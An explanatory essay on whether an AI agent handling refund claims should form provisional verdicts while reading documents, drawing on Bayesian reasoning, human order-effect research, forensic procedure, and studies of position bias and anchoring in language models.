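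In its guide for Gemini models as of June 2026, Google lets developers choose how far an agent should favor speed over analyzing every available policy and document. Its sample prompt for agents leans towards completeness, with instructions to "avoid premature conclusions" and to check all sources of information before deciding that an option doesn't apply. Google says researchers evaluated the prompt on tasks where an agent must follow a complicated rulebook while dealing with users, which is close to the refund agent's job.

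### Valuing a document before opening it

The refund agent could skip the order record because it knew that the worst possible contents would only halve the odds. A real agent doesn't know this. The order record might contain a colleague's note that the shop had already paid. The agent has to use the file's name and what it has read so far to guess how much the file could matter, and it makes that guess with the same model that formed the early verdict. If that model is too confident in the claim, it will also underestimate how much the unopened files could change the verdict. Reasoning about whether to open a one-page file can also take as many tokens as reading it, which is a good argument for opening every file in a folder of six short documents.

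Defenders of early stopping can reply that the agent doesn't need a precise value for each document if it sets its threshold by what is at stake and whether it can undo a mistake. If approving a valid claim gains *G* and approving an invalid one loses *L*, the agent needs odds above *L* / *G* that the claim is valid. With a gain of 10 and a loss of 30, that is 3 to 1. If the shop could usually recover half of a wrong payment, the loss would be 15 and the agent could approve above 1.5 to 1. If the claim were for a whole shipment and the loss were 300, the agent would need odds above 30 to 1, and the favourable delivery note would no longer be enough.

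Developers' advice already follows this pattern. Google separates low-risk actions that only read from high-risk ones that change something. Anthropic suggests telling the model to check, before it changes a system, that the evidence supports that specific change, because a familiar-looking symptom may have a different cause. For agents that handle money, Anthropic recommends telling the model never to send a payment, even one a person has approved. The model prepares the request and a person releases it. Developers whose agents are meant to send payments leave this rule out and have a person approve each one. If the refund agent only prepares requests, the shop can still reverse the agent's approval before any money moves. The agent can therefore approve on less evidence, provided that it lists the files it hasn't opened and the person releasing the payment looks at the list.

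This answers only part of the objection. The stakes determine how damaging an unread document would have to be to change the verdict, but not how likely it is to be that damaging. A shop that handles many claims can estimate that likelihood by taking a random sample of the claims its agent decided early, having the agent read the remaining files, and counting how often the verdict changes. If reading inspection reports reverses 4% of approvals and reading order records reverses almost none, the developer can require the agent to read inspection reports and let it decide whether to read order records.

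## The case for judging provisionally and revising

An agent that stops reading early has to keep a running estimate of the answer, and an agent that plans to read the whole folder could do the same. After each document, it would choose the best answer so far and revise it if a later document gave it reason to. The case for doing this is that a provisional answer helps the agent decide what to look for, and that having one does no harm if the agent updates its credence correctly.

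### Reading with a hypothesis

Suppose the inspectors' report on the espresso machine is three pages long and lists the serial number in a table of forty entries. An agent with no view about the refund has no particular reason to stop at that entry. One that leans towards approval can ask how it might be wrong, and consider that the customer may have kept the new machine and sent back an old, cracked one. To rule that out, the agent must compare the serial number in the report with the one in the order record, so it knows which entry matters before it opens the file. The agent needs only the hypothesis for this, not the leaning, and could list every way the claim might be true or false without favouring any. But that list has no natural end, and a leaning helps the agent decide which possibilities to check first.

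People seem to form provisional judgments as they read, whether they want to or not. In *Biased and Biasing*, Dror (2025) describes how expectations and past experience affect whether and how the brain processes incoming information. Dror considers these influences indispensable because they make thinking efficient, but also traces much cognitive bias to them.

A prior belief can also help a reader find real flaws. Kelly, in *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization*, imagines Cebes, who is convinced that humans have no immortal souls, listening to Socrates argue that they do. In one version, Cebes rejects the argument simply because he thinks its conclusion is false. In another, his disbelief makes him examine the argument so closely that he finds an equivocation he would otherwise have missed. Kelly thinks the second Cebes does nothing wrong. He rejects the argument because of the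 equivocation, which would be just as good a reason if a believer in immortal souls had found it. Similarly, an agent that leans towards rejecting the refund might read the customer's letter closely enough to notice that she dates the crack to the day before the delivery, which counts against her claim regardless of why the agent read so closely.

### Why the order of the documents should not matter

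A reader's early verdicts depend on which document came first. For a coherent reader the final verdict does not. Let *V* mean that the claim is valid, *I* that it is invalid, and let *e*₁ and *e*₂ be the contents of two documents. Bayes' theorem gives

*P*(*V* | *e*₁, *e*₂) / *P*(*I* | *e*₁, *e*₂) = [*P*(*V*) / *P*(*I*)] × [*P*(*e*₁, *e*₂ | *V*) / *P*(*e*₁, *e*₂ | *I*)].

Suppose the documents are conditionally independent, which means that for someone who already knew whether the claim was valid, reading one would reveal nothing about the other. The last factor then splits into a separate likelihood ratio for each document:

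posterior odds = prior odds × ratio of *e*₁ × ratio of *e*₂.

Multiplying the ratios gives the same result in any order. The favourable delivery note has a ratio of 4.5 and the unfavourable order record has a ratio of 0.5. If the refund agent reads the delivery note first, its odds rise from 2.33 to 10.5 and then fall to 5.25, and it would approve after each document. If it reads the order record first, its odds fall to 1.17, at which point it would reject, and then rise to 5.25. Either way, the agent ends with a credence of 0.84 and approves.

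With independent documents, the current odds also summarize everything the agent has read so far. The agent could forget the delivery note, carry forward the figure of 10.5, and still reach the right answer, which is useful if its harness may soon condense its context. This advantage doesn't extend to documents that depend on each other, because the agent can't work out what the photograph adds unless it remembers the letter's contents. Reading order still makes no difference to the final odds, since the joint ratio for *e*₁ and *e*₂ is the same whichever comes first.

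According to what Kelly calls the Commutativity of Evidence Principle, the order in which one acquires evidence makes no difference to what it is reasonable to believe. An agent that satisfies this principle can form any number of interim verdicts.

### When an early verdict discounts later evidence

Now suppose the agent gives only half weight to evidence against its current verdict. Its decision then depends on which of the two documents it reads first. Halving the weight in log-odds (the logarithm of the odds) means taking the square root of the likelihood ratio, so 4.5 becomes 2.12 and 0.5 becomes 0.71. The agent gives its first document full weight and then forms a verdict. If it starts with the delivery note, the odds rise to 10.5 and it leans towards approval. The discounted order record lowers the odds only to 7.42, so it approves. If it starts with the order record, the odds fall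 to 1.17 and it leans towards rejection. The discounted delivery note raises the odds only to 2.47, a credence of 0.71, so it rejects because it needs 0.75 to approve.

| How the agent updates | Delivery note first | Order record first |
|---|---|---|
| Full weight to everything | 0.84, approve | 0.84, approve |
| Half weight to both documents | 0.78, approve | 0.78, approve |
| Half weight to evidence against its current verdict | 0.88, approve | 0.71, reject |
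| Half weight to its own previous log-odds at each step | 0.57, reject | 0.80, approve |

(Treating the initial 0.7 as a verdict to reject doesn't help. The agent in the third row would then end at 0.78 or 0.71, still on opposite sides of the threshold.)

An agent that underrates all new evidence equally is too cautious, but the order of the documents doesn't affect it. The last row shows the opposite failure, in which the agent gives too little weight to its earlier conclusions, so whatever it read last decides the case. *The effects of base rate neglect on sequential belief updating* draws the same distinction for people. Its simulated observers who reweight all new evidence are unaffected by its order, while those who underweight their prior beliefs show recency.

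Interim verdicts are harmless only if they don't change how much weight later evidence gets. The extreme case of giving later evidence too little weight is the dogmatism that Kelly takes from the philosopher Saul Kripke. The dogmatist reasons that if his belief is true, any evidence against it must be misleading, so he can ignore it. If he consults two equally reliable authorities who disagree, he will believe whichever he visited first, even if he chose that one because its office was closer to his home.

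A more common failure is harder to spot. In the experiments Kelly discusses, people on both sides of the death penalty debate read the same mixed set of studies and came away further apart. Each side examined the opposing studies more closely and found flaws in them, many of them real. Similarly, a refund agent leaning towards approval could look for an innocent explanation of the order record, find a plausible one, and rightly treat the record as weaker evidence. But it might never ask whether the courier marks half of all boxes as damaged to protect himself from complaints, which would weaken the delivery note. Each step is sound, but the overall judgment is skewed towards approval. Kelly argues that how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis depends on which rival explanations one has thought of, so searching for rivals on only one side gives existing beliefs an advantage. To avoid this,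 the agent should look equally hard for other explanations of the evidence that supports its view.

An agent can also discard a possibility too soon. *Ambiguity and Partial Bayesian Updating* (2021) describes a decision maker who starts with several prior probability distributions, keeps only some of them after the first piece of information, and applies Bayes' rule to those. The first selection carries forward, so early information has more influence than later information, an effect called primacy. Similarly, an agent that deletes the possibility of a swapped machine from its notes after reading a favourable delivery note may no longer have that possibility to update when it reaches the serial number.

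### What happens when people judge at every step

In 1992, the psychologists Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn published the belief-adjustment model, which predicts when people's judgments will depend on order. It is one of the anchor-and-adjust models, in which, as *A Pragmatic Account of the Weak Evidence Effect* explains, people move their belief up or down according to how the strength of new evidence compares with a reference point. With a neutral reference point of zero, the model is

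*S*ₖ = *S*ₖ₋₁ + *w*ₖ × *s*(*x*ₖ),

where *S*ₖ is the belief after the *k*-th item, on a scale from 0 to 1, *s*(*x*ₖ) is the strength of that item, from −1 to 1, and *w*ₖ is the weight it receives. The weight depends on the current belief. As Ibrahim and Shehata (1993), in *Information Sequence, Response Mode and Asset Valuation Judgment*, describe this contrast effect, the stronger the belief, the more negative information reduces it and the less positive information raises it. In the simplest case, the weight is *S*ₖ₋₁ for negative items and 1 − *S*ₖ₋₁ for positive ones.

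In this example, belief starts at 0.7, the delivery note has a strength of 0.6, and the order record has a strength of −0.3. Reading the note first raises belief to 0.88, and the order record then lowers it to 0.62. Reading the order record first lowers belief to 0.49, and the note then raises it to 0.80, so the document read last has more influence. In this simplest case, the gap between the two final beliefs is the product of the two strengths, ignoring signs (0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18), wherever belief starts. Two favourable documents produce no gap, because each removes a fixed share of the remaining doubt.

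These calculations apply to step-by-step judgment, where people state a belief after every item. Order can also affect end-of-sequence judgment, where people state a belief only after the last item. Hogarth and Einhorn proposed that people in this case often anchor on the first item, combine the rest into one impression, and adjust once, which produces primacy when the items are few and simple. When the items are complex, people update as they go instead, and recency returns. Over long sequences, new items move them less and less, which pushes towards primacy again.

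The step-by-step predictions have some support. *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) reports recency effects when the evidence conflicted, and larger effects when the conflicting items were further apart in value. Training meant to help subjects understand the task did not remove the recency effects. *Recency Effects in the Auditor's Belief-Revision Process* (1990) applies the model to auditors, who revise their view of a company's accounts as they gather evidence, much as the refund agent does while reading its folder.

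Newer research suggests that only a minority of people are swayed by the order in which they see evidence. In *The Structure of Sequential Updating*, Sarnoff (2025) showed participants four signals of known reliability, one at a time, and asked for a probability after each. Between a quarter and a third gave answers that depended on the order. They overreacted when the last signal conflicted with the earlier ones, and their final probabilities were 25 to 57 percentage points lower than when the conflicting signal came earlier. The rest showed almost no order effect.

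But nearly everyone made another error. Sarnoff compared each update a person made in a sequence with one the same person made from the same starting probability when the experimenter supplied it. A coherent updater would give the same answer in both cases. Participants tended to end with more extreme beliefs, by up to 15 percentage points, when they had built up the starting probability themselves. They seem to have looked back over the whole run of signals instead of updating from their last answer. An agent that rereads its old notes at every step could similarly count the delivery note twice, once in its running credence and again as new evidence.

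Neither result shows that stating an early verdict makes later judgment worse. An experiment described in *Evaluating the validity of testimony* (Otgaar, De Beuf and colleagues, 2024) comes closer. Students acting as jurors gave a tentative verdict and later a final one. Those who had first said innocent tended to acquit, and those who had said guilty were more likely to convict. Otgaar and colleagues interpret this as the first verdict influencing the second, but the same pattern would appear if some jurors were more lenient than others throughout.

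### Recording a judgment before the context can bias it

Forensic science offers a reason besides efficiency to judge early. A fingerprint examiner who sees a suspect's clear print before analysing a smudged one from the crime scene may begin to find the clear print's features in the smudge. *Sequential Unmasking*, a 2008 letter by a group of scientists, proposed a procedure of that name for DNA analysis. It requires the examiner to analyse and document the crime-scene evidence before seeing the suspect's sample.

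The original procedure let examiners revise their first analysis without limit as long as they documented the changes. Dror, Thompson and colleagues (2015), in *Context Management Toolbox*, object that documenting a biased change only makes the bias easier to see. In their version, linear sequential unmasking, examiners also record how confident they are in the first analysis. They can then justify revising a tentative judgment fairly easily, but changing a confident one might require a second examiner's blind review, or the laboratory might forbid it. Dror and colleagues cite an FBI study of a mistaken identification in which the examiner had made substantial revisions after seeing the suspect's print.

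The refund agent could use the same protection. If it knows the serial number from the order record, it may read an unclear 3 in a photograph as the 8 it expects. The harness can prevent this by withholding the order record until the agent has saved its own transcription and noted which digits it was unsure about.

However, the forensic examiner first records only a reading of one piece of evidence, not a view on whether the prints match or the suspect is guilty. Sequential unmasking is therefore a good argument for judging each document early, but the overall verdict can still wait. An agent that records "approve" after seeing the photograph has created the kind of expectation that the procedure is meant to keep from the examiner.

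It is also hard to say what an agent should read first. An expanded version of the procedure ranks material by how objective, relevant and biasing it is, but experts can disagree about the ranking. Otgaar and colleagues gave 52 legal psychologists a fictional child abuse case with a video of the child's police interview, a transcript of it, and the suspect's statement. Nineteen would read the transcript before watching the video, and sixteen would watch the video first. Both groups would read the suspect's statement last. Some considered the video the most accurate evidence, while others worried that the child's visible emotions would sway them. A developer has a similar choice about when an agent should read the customer's letter, which explains what the photograph shows but is also one-sided.

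### Leaning towards an answer without relying on it

Flamini (2024), in *An Account of Suspended Judgment as Suspended Acceptance*, describes a middle way between holding no view and acting on the one you have. It relies on the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen's distinction between believing a claim and accepting it. To accept a claim is to use it deliberately as a premise when deciding what to do or think in a particular context, whether or not you believe it. For example, a defence lawyer can accept that her client is innocent without having an opinion on whether he is. To suspend acceptance is to use neither the claim nor its negation as a premise, even if you believe one of them.

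Flamini's example is a detective, Jana, who believes that a politician, Tex, committed a murder, mainly because she hates him. She knows that a partisan investigation could get her fired, so she presupposes neither his guilt nor his innocence. She collects all the relevant evidence and discovers that Tex's wife did it. In Flamini's view, Jana suspended judgment in one sense while believing the whole time that Tex was guilty, and her beliefs were consistent. This is close to Wagner's hypothetical suspension, as when the lay judge sets aside the inadmissible tape.

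If the refund agent suspended acceptance, it would admit that, after the letter and the photograph, it has a credence of 0.8 that the claim is genuine. But it would not treat the claim as genuine when choosing which files to open, interpreting the inspectors' report, or deciding whether to release the money. It wouldn't have to claim an open mind that it might not have.

Acceptance can change as the evidence comes in. Flamini suggests that when Jana finds good but insufficient evidence against the wife, she might accept the wife's guilt as a guide to what to investigate next, for instance by looking for more evidence that confirms it. This seems a risky example, since looking for confirmation is how she would have gone wrong with Tex. It is safer to ask what should turn up if the working answer is true, and then check whether it does. The agent could accept that the claim is genuine for the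 purpose of that check, without accepting it for the purpose of paying.

Flamini considers it practically incoherent to suspend acceptance of a claim while using one's belief in it in the same context. An agent would be doing this if it skipped the inspectors' report because it believed the customer was honest, and a developer could see this in the agent's stated reasoning. The half-weight discount is harder to detect, because an agent might never use "the claim is genuine" as a premise and still find every unfavourable document a little less convincing than it should. Resolving to be neutral may not be enough, at least for people. Dror warns that nobody can remove a bias by willpower and that trying can make it stronger.

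Jana has to rely on resolve to avoid defending her first verdict, but a developer can use software to prevent this in an agent. The harness could give each remaining document to a fresh copy of the model that has not seen the verdict, and ask how much more likely the document's contents would be if the claim were valid than if it were not. The copy would also lack the hypothesis that led the first agent to check the serial number, so the first agent would need to pass on its questions but not its verdict. If documents depend on each other, as the letter and the photograph do, the copy would have to see them together.

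## Does document order change a verdict when the model has the full text?

A developer could try to avoid early verdicts by putting all six refund files into one prompt and asking for a decision only at the end. The agent would then have no interim verdict to defend. But a language model's verdict often still depends on the order of the files, which wouldn't affect a coherent reader. How much the order matters depends on what the model has to do with the text.

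Researchers use the term position bias for three effects. A model may find facts more easily in some places than in others, and so miss a mismatched serial number in the third file that it would have noticed in the last. It may prefer an option because of its place in a list, such as choosing whichever of "approve" and "reject" the prompt lists first. Or it may notice every fact but give a courier's note more weight than an inspectors' report because the note came first. An agent can have one of these biases without another, so evidence that it finds facts reliably wherever they appear doesn't show that it weighs them fairly.

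### Finding a fact

In *Lost in the Middle* (2023), Nelson Liu and colleagues gave models a question and a set of documents, only one of which held the answer, and varied that document's position. Models did best when it came first or last. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell by more than 20 percentage points when the document was in the middle, according to *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026).

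That drop has mostly disappeared in newer models. Li and colleagues ran a similar test on them, with 20 documents and the answer at one of five positions. In English, accuracy at the best and worst positions differed by 2.1 points for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and 2.7 for DeepSeek-V4, compared with 6.8 for Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model. Accuracy varied even less by position when DeepSeek's models wrote out long reasoning before answering. But these figures compare averages over hundreds of questions. If moving a document makes ten right answers wrong and ten wrong answers right, the average stays the same even though twenty answers have changed.

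The effect of position also depends on the length of the input. Veseli, Chibane and colleagues (2025), in *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits*, placed the relevant text at the beginning, middle or end of inputs that filled between 6% and 100% of a model's maximum context. In the six open models they tested, the drop in performance for text in the middle was largest when the input filled up to half of the context. Beyond that, the advantage of the beginning faded but that of the end remained, so the models did better the closer the relevant text was to the end. An agent with six short files is well within the first half of its context, but one that has been reading for hours may be past it, and would then be most likely to overlook its earliest document.

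Veseli and colleagues also paired each inference question with one that asked only for a fact the inference depended on. When a model got the factual question right, its accuracy on the inference question varied much less with position, and for some models hardly at all. Much of the apparent bias in reasoning may therefore be a failure to find the fact.

Document order may matter less in working systems than in controlled tests. Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2025), in *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?*, studied systems that search a collection and paste the top passages into the prompt. For more than 60% of queries, the top ten passages included at least one that was highly distracting. When a model gives less weight to a position, it discounts distracting passages there as well as useful ones. The overall effect on accuracy was therefore marginal, and arranging the passages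 to suit the model's positional bias worked no better than shuffling them. But this result is also an average, and order could still change the verdict for a customer whose only favourable document is in a position the model neglects.

### How position gets into the calculation

Most language models are transformers, which process text in layers. In each layer, attention updates each token's internal representation using a weighted mix of token representations. A causal mask limits this mix to the token itself and the tokens before it.

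To see the effect of this, suppose three refund files are one token each, in the order letter, delivery note, inspectors' report. Each token attends equally to itself and every token before it. The model produces its answer from the last position, which after one layer contains a third of each file. In the second layer, that position averages the three representations from the first. The letter makes up all of its own representation, half of the note's and a third of the report's, so its share of the last position rises to (1 + 1/2 + 1/3) / 3, or about 0.61.

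| What the last position contains | Letter | Delivery note | Inspectors' report |
|---|---|---|---|
| After one layer | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| After two layers | 0.61 | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| After two layers, if each token keeps half of its own representation every time | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.44 |

*On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) derives this compounding for the general case and finds that deeper layers strengthen the bias towards the earliest tokens. The last row of the table adds a residual connection, which combines a token's existing representation with the information it takes in from other tokens. The final file regains its influence, and the middle file has the least. Many positional encodings, which encode each token's place in the text, also favour the end by giving distant tokens less weight.

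*A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (2026) combines the mask, the residual connections and the encodings, and derives influence curves that are often U-shaped. Across 30 combinations of model and dataset, its estimates of each token's influence on the output had about 85% less error than estimates that left out residual connections or gave them a fixed strength. A trained model learns where to attend, so these curves describe a starting tendency that a relevant enough document can overcome.

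Training can also produce primacy. Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in a paper also titled *Lost in the Middle*, trained three small language models from scratch on lists of 64 nouns. One task was to recall the whole list in any order, so every position mattered equally. The models recalled nearly everything but tended to start from the beginning. When the task was to recall only the last few words, the models did better on words closer to the end. When trained on both tasks at once, the two GPT-2 models were weakest in the middle of the list.

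To check whether the causal mask was responsible, Salvatore and colleagues gave the whole-list task to two other kinds of network. A recurrent network, which reads one word at a time and keeps a running memory, also favoured the beginning. T5, whose encoder lets each word attend to words on both sides, did not. They then disrupted the attention sinks, opening tokens that attract a large share of attention despite carrying little meaning. This removed the primacy effect and worsened recall of the whole list, but it didn't affect recall of the last few words. So at least in these models, primacy came from something they used to remember long lists, though recalling random nouns is very different from weighing evidence.

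Reading in one direction doesn't always make a model favour what it reads first. *Mixing Matters* (Behera, Solanki and Anand, 2026) compares a transformer with two state-space models, which also carry a running memory forward, by varying the position of an answer among ten documents. The transformer was 5.2 points more accurate when the answer came first than when it was in the middle. The state-space models showed no advantage at the beginning, although all three models favoured the end. On a smaller set of questions, a different prompt template cut the transformer's advantage at the beginning from 7.0 points to 0.5, so a developer can change the bias substantially without changing the model.

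### What "Bias by Necessity" proves

Wu, Guo and Yiu (2026) argue in *Bias by Necessity* that primacy, anchoring and dependence on order are mathematically unavoidable in models with a causal mask. They assume that some token attends to an earlier one, that no token attends to a later one, and that the model's output depends on both the content and the position of the tokens.

Wu and colleagues' first theorem states that, for any model of the kind they study, reordering some input changes the probability of some output. This follows almost directly from their assumption that position affects the output, and the theorem doesn't give a minimum size or a direction for the change. They define primacy bias as any difference in output between an input and its reversal, so a model that always favoured the last document would count as having it. To show that the bias favours earlier documents, they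 use a lemma that earlier positions always receive more total attention. But the proof assumes that later tokens attend equally to the two positions being compared, which need not be true of a trained model.

The second theorem is about anchoring. If a number comes before a question and the model attends to it, some information about the number reaches the answer, even if the number is irrelevant. The theorem doesn't establish how far the answer moves, or that it moves towards the number, so Wu and colleagues rely on measurements for that. They put an irrelevant number at one of eight places in a short passage and asked 12 models, mostly from the GPT-4 generation, for an estimate. The later the number appeared in the passage, the less it pulled the estimates towards it.

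Their third theorem concerns how many runs it takes to correct for document order by averaging the model's results. Averaging over every possible order of *n* documents takes *n*! runs, or 720 for six refund files. Averaging over *k* randomly chosen orders instead leaves an expected error of at most 1 / (2√*k*), which is five percentage points for 100 runs and one for 2,500.

Only exact averaging over orders requires a factorial number of runs. If the files are independent of one another, giving each to a fresh copy of the model and multiplying the likelihood ratios takes only six runs, and the result can't depend on the order because no copy receives more than one file.

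### Preferring an option

Order effects are largest when a model compares two things of similar quality. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, had four models judge pairs of summaries of 200 *Guardian* science articles. They showed every pair in both orders and kept the summaries similar in length, because judges tend to prefer longer ones. When the judges had to pick a winner, swapping the order reversed the choice in 24% of pairs for the most stable judge, GPT-OSS-120b, and in 53% for the least stable, DeepSeek-V3.1, close to the 50% expected from choosing at random.

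The direction of the bias depended on the prompt's layout. In seven of eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge favoured the summary next to the article, which was the first if the article came before the pair and the second if it came after. The same judge could show primacy in one prompt and recency in another. Zarei and colleagues think that position determines the verdict when the judge can't see a clear difference in quality. Letting the judges answer "equal" and asking them to reflect on each criterion separately reduced disagreement between the two orders by 44% to 65% in every combination, so some of the bias comes from being unable to suspend judgment.

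Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2025) show in *Fragile Preferences* how position could override a model's real preference, which does more harm than breaking a tie between equally good options. Suppose a model values option A at 5 and option B at 5.1, and adds 0.2 to whichever comes first. It always picks the first option, just as it would if the two were tied. Now add uniform random noise of up to 0.4 in either direction to the first option's value. The model picks A 62.5% of the time when A comes first, but picks B 87.5% of the time when B comes first, which reveals that it prefers B.

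Yin and colleagues ran this test on three small models from 2024 by raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's choices more random. The models chose between paint colours for a child's room, in four tiers of quality. With almost no randomness, each model picked the same position at least 98% of the time in every tier. With more randomness, the models showed a statistically significant preference for one of the colours in 8 of the 12 combinations of model and tier, a preference that the order had hidden. In this test and a similar one with résumés, the models tended to favour the first option when both were good and the second when both were poor.

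A more capable model can have the same problem. In *Tampered ML* (2026), models compared an original research design with a tampered version, and often picked the original in only one of the two orders. In 92% of the cases where Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 did this, it identified the methodological flaw when explaining its correct choice, yet chose the flawed design in the other order.

### Weighing conflicting evidence

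The refund agent's task is closer to a test in which documents disagree. Fitch (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Order*, gave Google's small Gemma 4-e4b model two short texts that recommended different words, such as "Agile" and "Waterfall", and asked which to use. Each pair appeared in four versions, with each word in each position and under each label, to cancel out any bias the model has toward the word itself.

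Averaged over 13 pairs, the model favoured the text it read first under all ten prompt wordings, but the strength of the effect depended on the wording. Moving a word from second place to first multiplied the odds that the model would choose it by about 1.4 under the weakest wording and 5.9 under the strongest. (The courier's favourable delivery note, by comparison, multiplies the odds of a valid claim by 4.5.) The effect was larger when the two texts differed only in the answer than when their wording also differed. In a direct comparison, describing a text as an official guideline or a fresh team update mattered about four times as much as its position. Fitch read the model's preference from the probability of a single word, so the model had no chance to reason first.

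*Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (2026) measures how much each piece of conflicting evidence contributes to an answer. It uses Shapley values, which average the difference a piece makes when added to different combinations of the others. When sources differed in perspective, the first of up to six pieces contributed about 47% in both Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, even after the evidence was shuffled. Shuffling is fairer over many cases because no type of document always gets the best position, but some document still gets that advantage in each case.

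Order can also affect an agent's notes. In *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization*, Ma (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for neutral overviews of 40 sets of three news articles about abortion, presenting each set in all six orders. Each set had one article in favour of abortion rights, one against and one neutral. The overviews were closer in meaning to whichever article came first, with no difference between the second and third positions. The effect was modest, and measures of shared wording and factual consistency showed no significant difference. An overview can resemble one article more than another without favouring its conclusion, so this is weaker evidence of bias than a changed verdict.

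Document order can change a verdict. In *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations*, Bounite and Iklassov (2026) reordered the evidence for 98 proposed actions. Six of seven models changed their decision about whether to allow the action in 17% to 91% of cases, and the seventh did so in 7%.

### Why reading everything does not remove the effect

Even when all six files are in the context, they still come in some order. If the customer's letter comes before the inspectors' report, the causal mask means that the model represents the letter without any information from later files, but represents the report with the letter already in view. If the report mentions wear around the crack, the model may represent that line differently after reading in the letter that the machine arrived damaged. If the report comes first, the model reads the letter in light of the report instead. The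 evidence is the same in both cases, but the model calculates its verdict from different representations of it.

A model that reasons before answering can partly make up for this. Its reasoning comes after all the files and can draw on any of them, so it can reconsider the letter's claims in light of what the inspectors found. Li and colleagues examined 65 questions on which DeepSeek-V3.2 did better with long reasoning. In 38% of these cases, the model without long reasoning had failed to compare or reconcile conflicting documents. But GPT-OSS-120b reasoned before judging the summaries and still reversed its verdict on about a quarter of the pairs.

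The shop could run each large claim twice, with the files in opposite orders, and send it to a person if the verdicts differ. That would double the cost of running the model on these claims and catch only those where reversing the files changes the verdict. It would also miss a bias towards the files at both ends of the prompt, since reversal leaves the middle files in the middle.

Order effects in a full prompt also make early verdicts harder to study. An agent that opens its files one at a time may reach a different verdict when the order changes, even if it formed no view before reading them all. To attribute the difference to an early verdict, a researcher has to show that order affects that agent more than it affects the same model given all the files at once.

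## Do early verdicts survive later evidence that should change them?

Suppose the refund agent receives its files one at a time, in an order it didn't choose, and has to give a verdict after each one. It approves the refund after seeing the photograph. Later it receives the inspectors' report, which shows a mismatched serial number, and it still approves. The early verdict may have caused this, or the agent may have overlooked the mismatch or not understood what it implied. To find out whether the early verdict was responsible, a researcher has to compare the agent with the same model judging the same evidence without giving an early verdict.

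### Judging along the way or only at the end

One approach is to change when the model judges. In *Query Timing Produces Opposite Positional Biases Between LLMs and Humans*, Cekinmez, Wu and Griffiths tested whether judging step by step, rather than at the end of a sequence, affects language models the way it affects people. Many models diverged from people, and newer models had stronger positional biases than their predecessors. A developer therefore can't rely on Hogarth and Einhorn's model of human judgment to predict the direction of an agent's bias, or on the next model to remove it.

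Asking for a verdict after every file adds the agent's own answers to its context, but it also interrupts the reading. Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, isolate the effect of the earlier answer. They used the hospital records of 2,000 intensive-care patients, half of whom later needed a ventilator. At up to four points in a patient's first day, a model estimated the risk that the patient would need a ventilator within 24 hours, once from the patient's current state alone and once with its previous assessment as well.

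The previous assessment made the main model, Qwen3-8B, less accurate in 46% of cases and more accurate in 30%, and raised its average error by 3.6 percentage points. Average error rose in all eight models that Zeng and Zhang tested, by 0.4 to 3.6 points.

They then replaced Qwen3-8B's previous assessment with an invented one and left the patient's data unchanged. Raising the invented risk from 10% to 90% raised the new estimate by 26.2 percentage points on average, or about 3 points for every 10, as if the model gave 30% of the weight to its earlier verdict and 70% to the evidence. Suppose the refund agent used the same weights, and the files alone supported a credence of 0.70, which is too low to approve the refund. An earlier verdict of 0.90 would raise its credence to 0.3 × 0.90 + 0.7 × 0.70 = 0.76, enough to approve it.

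Relying on an earlier estimate isn't always a mistake. If the harness has cut a customer's letter to one line, the agent's old verdict may preserve something the summary lost. But the model in this experiment saw a summary of the previous 24 hours, and every assessment took place within 24 hours of admission. The summary therefore already covered the data behind the earlier verdict, so a model that also relied on the verdict counted those data twice.

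The earlier verdict influenced the estimate but did not prevent it from changing. When Zeng and Zhang kept the previous assessment constant and added strong evidence that the patient's breathing was getting worse, the estimated risk rose by 45 points. Equally strong evidence of improvement lowered it by 26, and irrelevant information did not change it. Part of this difference is because low estimates have more room to rise than to fall, but the model still responded more to strong bad news after a correction for this. A refund agent with the same tendency would respond more to evidence that a customer was cheating than to equally strong evidence that she was honest.

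Instructing the model to resist its previous verdict did not make it more accurate. An instruction to assess the current evidence before looking at the previous verdict reduced the verdict's pull by 1.4 points but did not significantly change accuracy. A warning that the previous verdict might be wrong or outdated reduced the pull by 1.3 points but increased the average error. Zeng and Zhang also tried a rule outside the model, which kept an estimate influenced by the previous verdict only if the patient's measurements had moved in the same direction. A strict version of the rule kept under 6% of these estimates, and the results were still no more accurate on average than those of a model that had never seen its previous verdict. The simplest remedy for a developer is to leave the verdict out of the context.

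Qwen3-8B is a small model, though, and it ranked patients by risk barely better than chance, scoring 0.545 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A model this poor at the task may rely on any number in its prompt, while a more accurate one might not.

*LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) reports the opposite pattern. Models proposed batches of experiments, received the results, and proposed more. A second model read their reasoning and estimated their beliefs at each step. These beliefs changed most after the first results and were better calibrated later, which the paper concludes rules out entrenchment. However, the models were abandoning general expectations from training about temperatures and ligands, which differs from abandoning a conclusion already written down about the case at hand.

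The strength of the early evidence may also matter. In *Elicitation Matters* (2026), a model estimated an unknown function from observations that arrived in sequence. When the observations carried little information, the model barely updated and stayed confident for longer. The order of the observations also affected its final belief, but not that of a standard statistical model given the same data.

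### When an unchanged answer is not anchoring

In *AbductionBench*, Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to name the group behind a series of cyberattacks. Each case had 15 to 25 items of evidence, spread over four to six turns. After every turn the model named one group, with all earlier evidence and its own earlier answers still in context. In 78.5% of 400 episodes, the model named the same group every time. About 326 episodes began with a wrong answer, and only seven of them ended with a right one. In two others, the model switched from a right answer to a wrong one.

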